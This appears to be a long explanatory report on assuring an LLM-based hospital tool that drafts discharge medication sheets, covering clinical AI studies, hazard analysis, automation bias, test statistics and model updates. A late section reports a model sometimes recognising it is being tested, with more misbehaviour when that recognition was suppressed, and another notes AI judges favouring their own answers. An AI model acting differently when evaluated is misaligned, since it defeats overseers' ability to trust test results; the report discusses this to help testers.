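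OpenEvidence, a specialised tool that many American doctors use, was the subject of a public dispute this summer. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that researchers at NYU Langone found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed both OpenEvidence and a rival specialised tool. Part of the test used public questions that the general-purpose models may have seen in training, and other AI models judged the answers. The researchers then added 100 questions based on doctors' real queries, and physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging serious flaws and an undisclosed conflict of interest, but the lead researcher stood by the study.

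*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In this study, 149 physicians compared answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence's users, again without knowing which tool had produced each answer. OpenEvidence did better than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on accuracy and the four other measures. But OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only about 1% of the physicians it contacted completed it. In each study, the kind of tool whose users had supplied the questions did better, so a hospital should be wary of applying either result to its own work.

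OpenEvidence is itself built on a large language model, so this dispute is about how much to adapt such a model and does not test Marcus's preference for systems like AlphaFold. Feng and colleagues also excluded requests for documentation and summaries, which are closer to what the discharge tool does.

Two studies of hospital documents show that a language model can write a good clinical document on average and still make more dangerous errors than a doctor. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which were written by AI. The overall scores were equal, but the AI summaries were less complete, and the reviewers rejected 3.1% of them. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, reviewers assessed ward records for patients with acute poisoning.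 They judged 3.1% of DeepSeek's records and 2% of ChatGPT's to have high potential for harm, compared with 0.8% of the physicians' records.

The hospital should also check that the tool would save time. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a randomised trial that 17 physicians completed at Kyoto University Hospital. Those who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute faster on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and they took longer to finish referral letters.

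Splitting the discharge tool's task is probably the best option. An ordinary program can compare the old and new medication lists and copy each dose onto the sheet, and pharmacists can write standard wording for the most common drugs. The language model would then write only the explanations that templates handle badly, such as how to fit six medicines around a patient's night shifts. If templates are good enough for nearly everyone, the hospital does not need the model.

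### Writing the intended-use statement

A statement of intended use is easy to write badly:

> The assistant uses advanced AI to support staff with discharge documentation and improve communication with patients. Staff should always apply their professional judgement.

This would allow a nurse to use the assistant for a newborn's discharge, a doctor to ask it for a dose, and a receptionist to let it answer a patient's email, without specifying what to check. After an accident, the hospital could not determine whether staff had used the assistant as intended.

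A better statement is longer and permits much less:

The tool drafts plain-language instructions for taking medicines at home. Ward nurses use it for adults going home from the general medical and surgical wards, after a pharmacist has confirmed the final medication list in the electronic record. A nurse checks every draft against that list before the patient receives it. Staff must not use the tool for children, pregnant patients, patients on chemotherapy, or anyone with a prescription on paper. The tool does not choose, calculate or change doses, answer patients' questions, or translate. If the medication list changes, the nurse discards the draft. If the tool is unavailable or rejects a draft, the nurse uses the pharmacy's standard form.

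The exclusions cover children because their doses often depend on weight, chemotherapy because a mistake can kill, and paper prescriptions because the tool has no access to them. Translation is excluded because the nurse may be unable to check a sheet in a language that only the patient reads.

The exclusions also have a drawback, because the hospital has to keep its old process for everyone they cover. Keeping it is partly an advantage, since staff who still fill in the standard form every day will know how to use it when the tool breaks down.

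Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, note that engineers can work out how dependable a system must be once it has a specific purpose. In this case, the hospital could decide how many dangerous sheets a year it would tolerate reaching patients, then calculate how well each safeguard has to work.

Staff will forget exclusions that appear only in a policy document. The tool can enforce most of them by blocking access to records from the children's ward and records without a pharmacist's confirmation. Paper prescriptions are harder for the tool to detect, so the pharmacist might have to confirm that none exist. If neither the tool nor a named person can enforce an exclusion, the hospital should assume that someone will eventually ignore it.

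### Finding hazards with STPA

Once the use is defined, the hospital can look for its hazards with a suitable method such as system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed. Older methods mostly look for parts that might break. STPA also looks for accidents in which every part works correctly but the parts interact badly, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains in applying it to a robot that assists with breast scans.

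*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) divides STPA into four steps. Analysts start by defining the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the discharge tool, the main loss is a medicine harming a patient. The hazard is that a patient goes home with instructions that differ from the current prescription.

They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what directs each part of the process and what information comes back. A doctor prescribes, a pharmacist confirms the list, the tool drafts the sheet, a nurse releases it, and the patient takes the medicines. Information comes back when a patient phones with a question or returns to hospital. The drawing alone may reveal that nobody tells the ward when a patient returns after following a faulty sheet.

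In the third step, the analysts take each action and ask how it could become unsafe. For the nurse's decision to release a sheet, they might write down these possibilities:

- The nurse never releases it, and the patient goes home without instructions.
- The nurse releases a sheet with a wrong dose.
- The nurse releases it before the doctor makes a final change.
- The nurse gives the patient the sheet and checks it afterwards.
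- The nurse stops checking after the first page, which lists six of the nine medicines.

Finally, the analysts ask why each of these might happen. A nurse could release a sheet too early because the screen does not show that the doctor has just changed a prescription. This could happen even if the model copied the old list correctly, the nurse checked the draft correctly, and the doctor made the right change. The hospital could prevent the accident by having the tool cancel a draft whenever the list changes. The analysts would then repeat the analysis for the new design, because cancelling drafts could delay discharges and tempt staff to work from an old printout.

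The method can reveal problems that a narrower analysis would miss. Bloomfield and Rushby cite researchers who applied it to a machine-learning system for monitoring prescriptions and found previously unrecognised hazards arising from how the system fitted into its social setting.

The analysts should also consider how well-meaning staff might misuse the tool. A nurse might type a question about two interacting drugs into a free-text box meant for notes, or a short-staffed ward might use the tool for patients the statement excludes. Removing the box would prevent the first misuse, and locking the tool to certain wards would prevent the second.

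Gradual widening of the tool's use is harder to notice because each change seems reasonable. The hospital might begin with patients on three medicines or fewer, then add patients on ten because the first month went well. A manager might later allow drafts for care homes, where staff rather than the patient will follow the instructions. By the end of the year, the hospital could be using the tool for a job that nobody has analysed. To catch this, the hospital can record the ward, type of patient and number of medicines for each draft, and compare the totals with the intended-use statement every month.

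An analysis of the discharge tool would include at least these five hazards:

| Hazard | How it could happen | Main safeguard | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | The model writes "two tablets" when the list gives one | Ordinary code copies every dose from the list | The list itself contains the wrong dose |
| Omitted drug | The model treats two similar inhalers as one | Code checks that every drug on the list appears on the sheet | The drug is missing from the list too |
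| Outdated list | A doctor changes a prescription after the tool has read the list | The tool cancels the draft when the list changes | The family doctor made a change that the hospital cannot see |
| Unreadable text | The draft uses long sentences or medical terms | Software checks the reading level, and the patient explains the plan back to the nurse | The patient is too embarrassed to admit confusion |
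| Unchecked draft | A busy nurse approves the draft without reading it | The tool prints only after the nurse has marked each drug as checked | The nurse marks every drug without looking |

Wrong doses and omissions deserve particular attention. Language models may invent critical details, such as the dose of an antidote, according to the poisoning study. *For the record*, a review of software that turns consultations into notes, explains that omissions can be harder to catch than wrong statements because a reviewer has to notice what is missing.

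Even STPA cannot guarantee a complete list, so limiting what the model can put on the sheet is safer than relying on spotting each kind of bad text afterwards.

### Safeguards for a model that will sometimes be wrong

Engineers can avoid faults, design a system to tolerate them, or manage the consequences of a failure. For machine learning, Bloomfield and Rushby focus on tolerating faults through defence in depth, which surrounds the machine-learning component with simpler checks so that no single failure causes an accident. They argue that instructions and fine-tuning will always leave some errors, and that a system built mainly on a language model cannot be dependable without some external check.

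The hospital can begin by restricting what goes into the model. If the model receives only the confirmed medication list and a few selected facts about the patient, it cannot include a discontinued drug from an old clinic letter. But leaving out too much creates a different hazard. A patient with a feeding tube needs different instructions, so the selected facts should include how the patient takes medicines.

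Restricting the tool's outputs matters more. The tool only needs permission to write drafts, so the hospital can withhold permission to change records, order drugs or send messages. Withholding those permissions gives the hospital some of the protection Marcus finds in narrow systems.

A fixed-rule core can handle the most dangerous step, as it does in UpDoc. In the discharge tool, ordinary code would fill in a table with each drug's name, dose and times, and the model would write only the explanation beside it. The code could reject any explanation containing a number or a word such as "half" or "double". This would block some harmless sentences, but it would stop the model from giving a dose that contradicts the table.

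Automatic checks can then compare the finished sheet with the list. Bloomfield and Rushby note that conventional software can check the answers to some tasks that only AI can perform, and this is partly true of a medication sheet. Code can confirm that every drug appears once and that no discontinued drug has returned, but checking whether "take it when you feel dizzy" is bad advice is much harder. A second language model might catch that sentence, though the hospital would then have to check that model too.

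Safeguards can also do harm. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes an output check that suppresses correct answers. False alarms are a particular problem when real errors are rare. Suppose 1 draft in 500 is dangerous, twice the rate in the earlier examples, and the hospital produces 550 drafts a day, about one of them dangerous. A filter that catches nearly all dangerous drafts but also stops 5% of good ones would raise about 27 false alarms a day, compared with about one real alarm. Nurses would soon ignore the alarms, so the hospital should measure false alarms as carefully as missed errors.

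The hospital also needs a fallback for when a check rejects a draft or the tool stops working. A train can usually fail safely by stopping, but a patient who goes home with no instructions may be in more danger than one with a clumsily worded sheet. The fallback should be the pharmacy's standard form, with a pharmacist on call for difficult cases. The tool should switch to it automatically after one failed attempt, because asking the model for new drafts until one passes would give a dangerous error more chances to get past the check.

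### What makes two layers independent

Suppose the filter and the nurse are the only safeguards. At the same rate of 1 dangerous draft in 500, the tool would produce 400 dangerous drafts a year. If the filter catches 95%, 20 remain. If the nurse catches 90% of those, 2 reach patients, or 1 in 100,000 of all drafts:

1/500 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 1/100,000

This calculation assumes that the layers are independent, which means that the nurse is just as likely to catch an error the filter missed as any other. Often this will be false. The filter easily catches a dose of 5,000 mg where the list says 5 mg, and so would a nurse. The errors it misses are likely to be subtler, such as advice to take a tablet "with breakfast" when it has to be taken on an empty stomach. If the nurse catches only half of the errors the filter missed, 10 dangerous sheets a year reach patients:

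1/500 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 1/20,000

The result is five times worse, even though the filter is as good as before and the nurse may still catch 90% of errors in unfiltered drafts. The hospital can't discover this by testing each layer separately, so it has to measure how many errors nurses catch in drafts that have passed the filter.

Layers also fail together if they rely on the same information. Suppose 10 of the 400 dangerous drafts come from an outdated medication list. The filter and the nurse both check the drafts against that list and find no difference, so all 10 reach patients. About 2 of the other 390 also reach patients, even if the layers are otherwise independent. A better filter would hardly help. Asking patients what they take at home would help more, because it gives the nurse a new source of information.

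A second AI model may be a less independent check than it appears, even when it comes from another company, because both models may make the same errors. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested models on difficult real cases that clinicians had chosen because each contained a detail likely to defeat pattern matching. The same failures recurred across models from different companies, so the researchers suspect a common weakness in the models' training data.

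AI judges can also favour their own answers. Feng and colleagues had the three general-purpose models judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians, and GPT-5.5 favoured its own particularly strongly. The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but ranked the others quite differently. Combining the three judges into a panel did not solve the problem, as the panel's rankings barely correlated with the physicians'.

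*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening.

The discharge tool's safeguards would be most independent if they used different methods and different information. Code could compare the doses, a nurse could judge whether the advice made sense for the patient, and a pharmacist could phone high-risk patients two days later to ask what they were taking. The call would come too late to prevent the first wrong dose but might prevent later ones.

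The layers can also affect one another through people's expectations. A nurse who sees "passed automatic safety check" on every draft may read less carefully than one who knows that nothing else has checked the drafts. The 90% catch rate could then fall as soon as the hospital installed the filter, even for obvious errors.

### How well professionals catch a model's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong. The study closest to the nurse's task is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The researchers gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the physicians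 agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

Training in how AI fails does not remove automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan randomly assigned 44 physicians to two groups after a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. One group received unmodified advice and scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases and averaged 73.3%. About 70% of the participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

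Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. An error rate of 12 in 40 would be unusually high, so these figures may not apply directly to everyday practice.

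Showing users an AI model's sources can both help and mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI answer with citations and let them revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

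The danger was greatest when the AI was wrong but its sources looked convincing. When physicians had started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign how convincing the citations were. Still, the difference is large enough to matter for the discharge tool, where an obvious design would link every line of the draft to the patient's record.

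Pathologists have done better in some studies. In a randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. They gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent but appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared directly with the two-thirds of faulty drafts that Biro's physicians missed.

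The better results may be partly because pathologists examine the tissue itself and can form their own opinion, whereas someone editing a fluent draft may never look at the underlying facts. How well review works also depends on the kind of error. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, but a language model's wrong instruction can read well.

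The hospital can base the nurse's check on these findings. The nurse should start with the pharmacist's list and find each drug on the sheet, without relying on links from the sheet back to the record. An omitted drug has no line on the sheet, so it has no link, but a nurse working through the list can easily see that it is missing. For the most dangerous drugs, such as insulin and blood thinners, the nurse could enter the dose from the list before the tool shows the draft.

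Warnings about particular drafts may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the physicians were told how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and saw a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three companies' models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The result is encouraging, but a green light beside a wrong draft could reassure a nurse just as a convincing citation reassured Chanda's physicians. The trial also tested both measures together, so it is unclear how much the traffic light contributed.

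*For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, checking 550 discharge sheets a day would take about 41 hours of nursing time. The sheets may be quicker to check than clinical notes, especially if code has already copied the doses, but the hospital should time the work on a busy ward before deciding how many nurses it needs.

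The hospital also should not count on nurses catching 90% of the errors that pass the filter. If they caught only a third, as Biro's physicians did with their faulty drafts, about 13 dangerous sheets a year would reach patients instead of 2. At that lower rate and without the filter, about 267 would. Until the hospital has measured how many errors its own nurses catch, it should plan for the lower rate, keep the model from handling doses, and have a pharmacist check the sheets for patients on the most dangerous drugs.

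## Testing the deployed system and knowing what the results show

Until the hospital group tests its discharge tool, the error rates and catch rates in its plans are guesses. A test can replace them with measurements, but these apply only to the system tested and to cases like those in the test.

### What to test, and on which patients

The hospital should test the deployed system, with the same model version, instructions, connection to patient records, dose-copying code, filter and screen that nurses will use. Testing the model alone could make the tool look either less safe or safer than it is. The model might miscopy doses in such a test, although in the finished tool the code copies them. It might also handle a tidy medication list well but fail on the hospital's records, where the same drug can appear under both a brand name and a generic name.

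Testers can count dangerous errors in the model's drafts, in the drafts that pass the filter, and in the sheets that nurses release. Errors in released sheets matter most to patients, but they are hard to count because few of the drafts that reach nurses contain an error. The hospital can instead plant known errors in drafts on a simulated ward, using the kinds of error that get past the filter. If nurses catch 54 of 60, their true miss rate is probably between 1 in 20 and 1 in 5.

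For the main test, the hospital should pick discharges at random from all the patients the intended-use statement covers, including those with messy records. A random sample will contain few unusual patients. If 1% of patients have feeding tubes, a sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them, which is too few to learn much from. The hospital can test the system separately on another 300 such patients, but it should not add them to the main sample, because they would distort the overall error rate.

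### Fixing the threshold and choosing the graders

The hospital should decide what counts as a pass before anyone sees the results, because people who have spent a year on a project can usually find a reason why an error was not dangerous. A clear rule might be that the tool passes if 3,000 drafts contain no error that could put a patient back in hospital.

If the team finds such an error, correcting the fault and rerunning that record isn't enough to pass the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repaired software is to run it for a long time without failure. A new instruction to a language model can affect every draft it writes, so the hospital should restart the test with new records.

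The hospital can set the threshold by the number of injuries it is willing to risk, or by comparison with its present sheets. Littlewood and Strigini say a comparison makes sense for robotic surgery, because surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. But Lee and colleagues note that many of the human or automated systems used as a baseline for AI were never formally certified. The hospital should have its present sheets graded in the same way, because "no worse than before" is a weak claim if nobody has counted the errors in the old sheets.

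Pharmacists who did not help build the tool would make good graders. They should compare each sheet with the patient's record, without knowing whether a nurse or the tool wrote it.

### What 3,000 clean drafts can prove

Suppose the pharmacists find no dangerous errors in 3,000 drafts. The tool may be perfect, or the hospital may have been lucky. If each draft has a probability *p* of containing a dangerous error, the probability that *n* independent drafts are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which a run this lucky would happen only 5% of the time:

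(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if *n* independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, and advised using it for more than 30 cases.

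For 3,000 clean drafts, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Across the group's 200,000 discharges a year, the tool could still produce up to 200 dangerous drafts. The true number may be much lower, but this test can't show by how much. If nurses missed two-thirds of the errors, as the physicians in Biro's simulation did, up to about 133 dangerous sheets would reach patients each year.

Stronger claims quickly become expensive. The last column below assumes that a pharmacist needs three minutes to check a draft:

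| Highest error rate, with 95% confidence | Dangerous drafts a year, at most | Clean drafts needed | Pharmacist hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 300 | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 3,000 | 150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 300,000 | 15,000 |

A rule that allows no errors can also reject a good tool. A tool that made a dangerous error once in 10,000 drafts would fail the 3,000-draft test about a quarter of the time. The hospital could instead test about 4,750 drafts and allow one error, which would support the same 0.1% limit but reject the good tool only about 8% of the time. The hospital has to choose this plan in advance, because switching to it after finding an error would defeat the purpose of a fixed threshold.

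### Ten versions of one record are not ten patients

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the testers had only 300 patient records and made ten versions of each by rewording the notes. If a record contains two inhalers with similar names, the model may confuse them in all ten versions or in none, so testing all ten provides less information than testing records from ten different patients.

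Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation. At 0, the versions of a record are no more alike than drafts for different patients, and at 1 they always give the same result. With *m* versions of each record and a correlation of *r*, the effective sample size is:

total drafts / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation is 0.5, the 3,000 drafts provide as much information as 3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 545, independent drafts. The upper limit on the error rate then rises from 0.1% to 3/545, or about 0.55%, so there could be as many as 1,100 dangerous drafts a year instead of 200. If the correlation were 1, the drafts would provide only as much information as 300 independent ones, and there could be as many as 2,000 dangerous drafts a year.

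If every draft passes, the test can't show the correlation, because all the results are the same. The hospital could estimate it from lesser faults, such as confusing sentences, or assume the worst case. Using 3,000 different patients would be better. Rewording is still a good way to find out whether small changes cause the tool to make errors.

The effect is also large in real tests of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a mathematics test that asks the same 250 questions in ten languages. When he accounted for the translations being related, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average score, was 1.88 times as large as when he treated all 2,500 questions as independent. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 707 independent questions. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, the same correction made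 the standard error about three times as large.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

By the rule of three, a system would have to run for about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without failure to show that it meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA examined several ways to shorten such a test in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and concluded that none was practical for software such as flight controls.

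Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than three centuries. Engineers can also fix each fault as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six rounds of repair. The trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last one alone would take more than 300,000 years to appear.

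Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the program and use the output that most of them produce. If each version failed once in a million runs and the failures were independent, two would hardly ever fail together. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testers can't easily rule out such joint failures in a highly reliable system. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

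Butler and Finelli found a partial exception for systems that rarely receive input. If a system received only one input a day and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, they could complete the test in about 16 months. The discharge tool has a similar advantage, because a computer could produce a year's drafts much faster than the wards need them. But testers must also determine whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli warn, and a pharmacist cannot check drafts as quickly as a computer can produce them.

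Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about what testing can show, then considered whether other evidence could support the claims that testing cannot. A good development method provides only limited evidence. If it has succeeded on all ten previous projects and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will succeed on the next is 11 in 12. Mathematical proofs can be stronger evidence, but they apply to a description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim, though usually not thousands of times stronger.

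The safety record of airliners suggests that engineers have often achieved a reliability they could not demonstrate beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody can know a new system is this reliable until it has been in service for a very long time. The difficulty is widely accepted. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability by statistical testing.

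Some engineers think that putting probabilities on design faults encourages self-deception, while others defend certifying software without a number because such tests are impossible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected both positions because the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone states it. They added that cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible, so more of the doubt now lay in the test equipment and the method of judging the answers. They also said they had not set a universal limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observed that even expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are "so often wrong".

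A general-purpose model is harder to assure than flight software because its users have little evidence from the design to add to their tests. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* concludes that random testing and red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail, provide very low confidence on their own. A hospital could support a claim of one dangerous error in 1,000 drafts, or perhaps one in 10,000 if it had enough pharmacists, but it has no good basis for claiming one in a million.

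If a use needs more reliability than that, the organisation should ensure that safety does not depend on the model providing it. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry that barred assessors from assuming safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. The dose-copying code is such a mechanism for the doses on a discharge sheet, but the hospital should not claim the same reliability for the model's advice on how to take a medicine.

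### How a clean result can mislead

A large test in which graders find no errors can still be misleading if the conditions differ from those on hospital wards or if the graders miss mistakes.

The test cases may not be representative. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, so engineers cannot assume that a test result from one site holds at another. A hospital can also make its own test unrepresentative by leaving out records that are difficult to grade. If those records account for 5% of discharges and the tool makes a dangerous error in 2% of them, it would produce 200 dangerous drafts a year that the test could not have detected.

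A model may also have seen the test questions during training, especially if they are public medical questions. It can then reproduce an answer without being able to work it out for a new patient. The model is much less likely to have seen the hospital's private records, especially those from after its training ended. But the supplier can still fit the tool to the test by rewriting the tool's instructions until it passes on the same 3,000 records. The hospital should withhold the final test records from the supplier and use them only once.

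Results can vary from run to run because language models usually choose their words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. An overall rate of dangerous drafts estimated from one draft for each of 3,000 randomly chosen records already accounts for this variation. But it does not show that each record is safe, because a record that produces a dangerous draft one time in 20 would pass a single run 95% of the time. Testing the riskiest records repeatedly can reveal such cases.

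Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, to get steadier scores, because that changes the behaviour testers are trying to measure. The exception is when they want to study the model at the lower setting. Testers of the discharge tool should use whatever setting the nurses will have.

Missed errors make the tool look safer than it is. If the pharmacists notice only 80% of dangerous errors, the limit after 3,000 clean drafts is 0.1% divided by 0.8, or 0.125%, which is 250 dangerous drafts a year. If they notice only a third, the limit is 600 a year. The hospital can measure how many they notice by planting errors among the drafts it gives them. An AI grader could read far more drafts, but it might miss the same kinds of errors that the drafting model makes. A sensible compromise would have pharmacists check everything the AI grader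 flags, plus a random sample of what it passes.

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a language model can pick up similar cues without anyone intending it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent.

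The statistics cannot correct for this, because the rule of three assumes that the chance of failure is the same in the test as in service. The problem is probably minor for a tool that only drafts medication sheets, and larger for an agent that can send messages or move money. Shadow deployment removes many of the clues that a tool is being tested, because the tool works on real cases. But it can't fully reproduce an agent's work, because the agent's actions have no real consequences while its output stays hidden.

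### When the model does well and its users do not

A test of the tool alone also leaves out the people who use it. In a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much difference this can make.

Researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Each participant said what might be wrong and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

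The researchers randomly assigned 340 participants to use GPT-4o, 343 to use Llama 3 and 314 to use Command R+. The other 301 formed a control group and could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of them used an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
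|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Participants with a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left important details out of their first message. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but participants often did not include it in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were not good at telling which were right. Small differences in wording could also change the advice greatly. Two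 people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The researchers gave the models medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their scores poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult.

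The participants were not ill, and they might have taken more care over their own symptoms. The data date from August to October 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current models, which could be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but thought it unclear whether the people using them would do better too. Anyone relying on the study to judge a current chatbot should look for a repeat with newer models, or run one.

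The study's method is more useful today than its numbers. Patients don't converse with the discharge tool, but they have to understand the sheets it produces, and a pharmacist's check that a sheet is accurate doesn't show that patients can follow it. To test that, the hospital could give each of 100 patients a sheet, a weekly pill box and dummy tablets, and ask them to fill the box. If 12 of them put the blood thinner in the wrong compartment, the sheet needs rewriting even if every dose on it is correct.

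## Keeping the evidence valid when the model or its use changes

If the discharge tool passes its tests in March, the hospital group has evidence about the version nurses used in March. By September, an infusion pump will be much the same, but the developer may have updated or withdrawn the model inside the discharge tool. The tool's supplier cannot cover this with a predetermined change control plan, because it does not know what the developer will train next.

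Developers have good reasons to replace models. New versions often make fewer mistakes, and old ones take up computers that could run the new ones. A hospital that refused every update would avoid new faults but also miss fixes, so it needs a way to examine each update before using it in patient care.

### Changes that call for new evidence

The model is only one of the things that can change:

| Change | Example in the discharge tool | What the hospital should repeat |
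|---|---|---|
| New model version | The developer retires the version that passed | A full comparison of the old and new versions |
| New instructions | The supplier tells the model to write shorter explanations | Tests on a standing set of records |
| New filter | The developer blocks more questions about drugs | The same tests, counting rejected drafts |
| New data source or tool | The tool starts reading letters from family doctors | The hazard analysis, then tests on records with such letters |
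| New users | Temporary nurses start checking drafts | The simulated-ward test with planted errors |
| Wider use | The hospital adds patients going to care homes | The hazard analysis, then tests on those patients |

A change that looks trivial can matter as much as replacing the model. If the supplier limited each explanation to 40 words, the model might leave out the warning not to take a tablet with grapefruit juice.

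Developers can also change a system without changing the model's name. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, smaller AI systems called classifiers screened requests for dangerous content, and the service passed almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August, which reduced these substitutions by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 itself could then answer more questions about symptoms and laboratory results.

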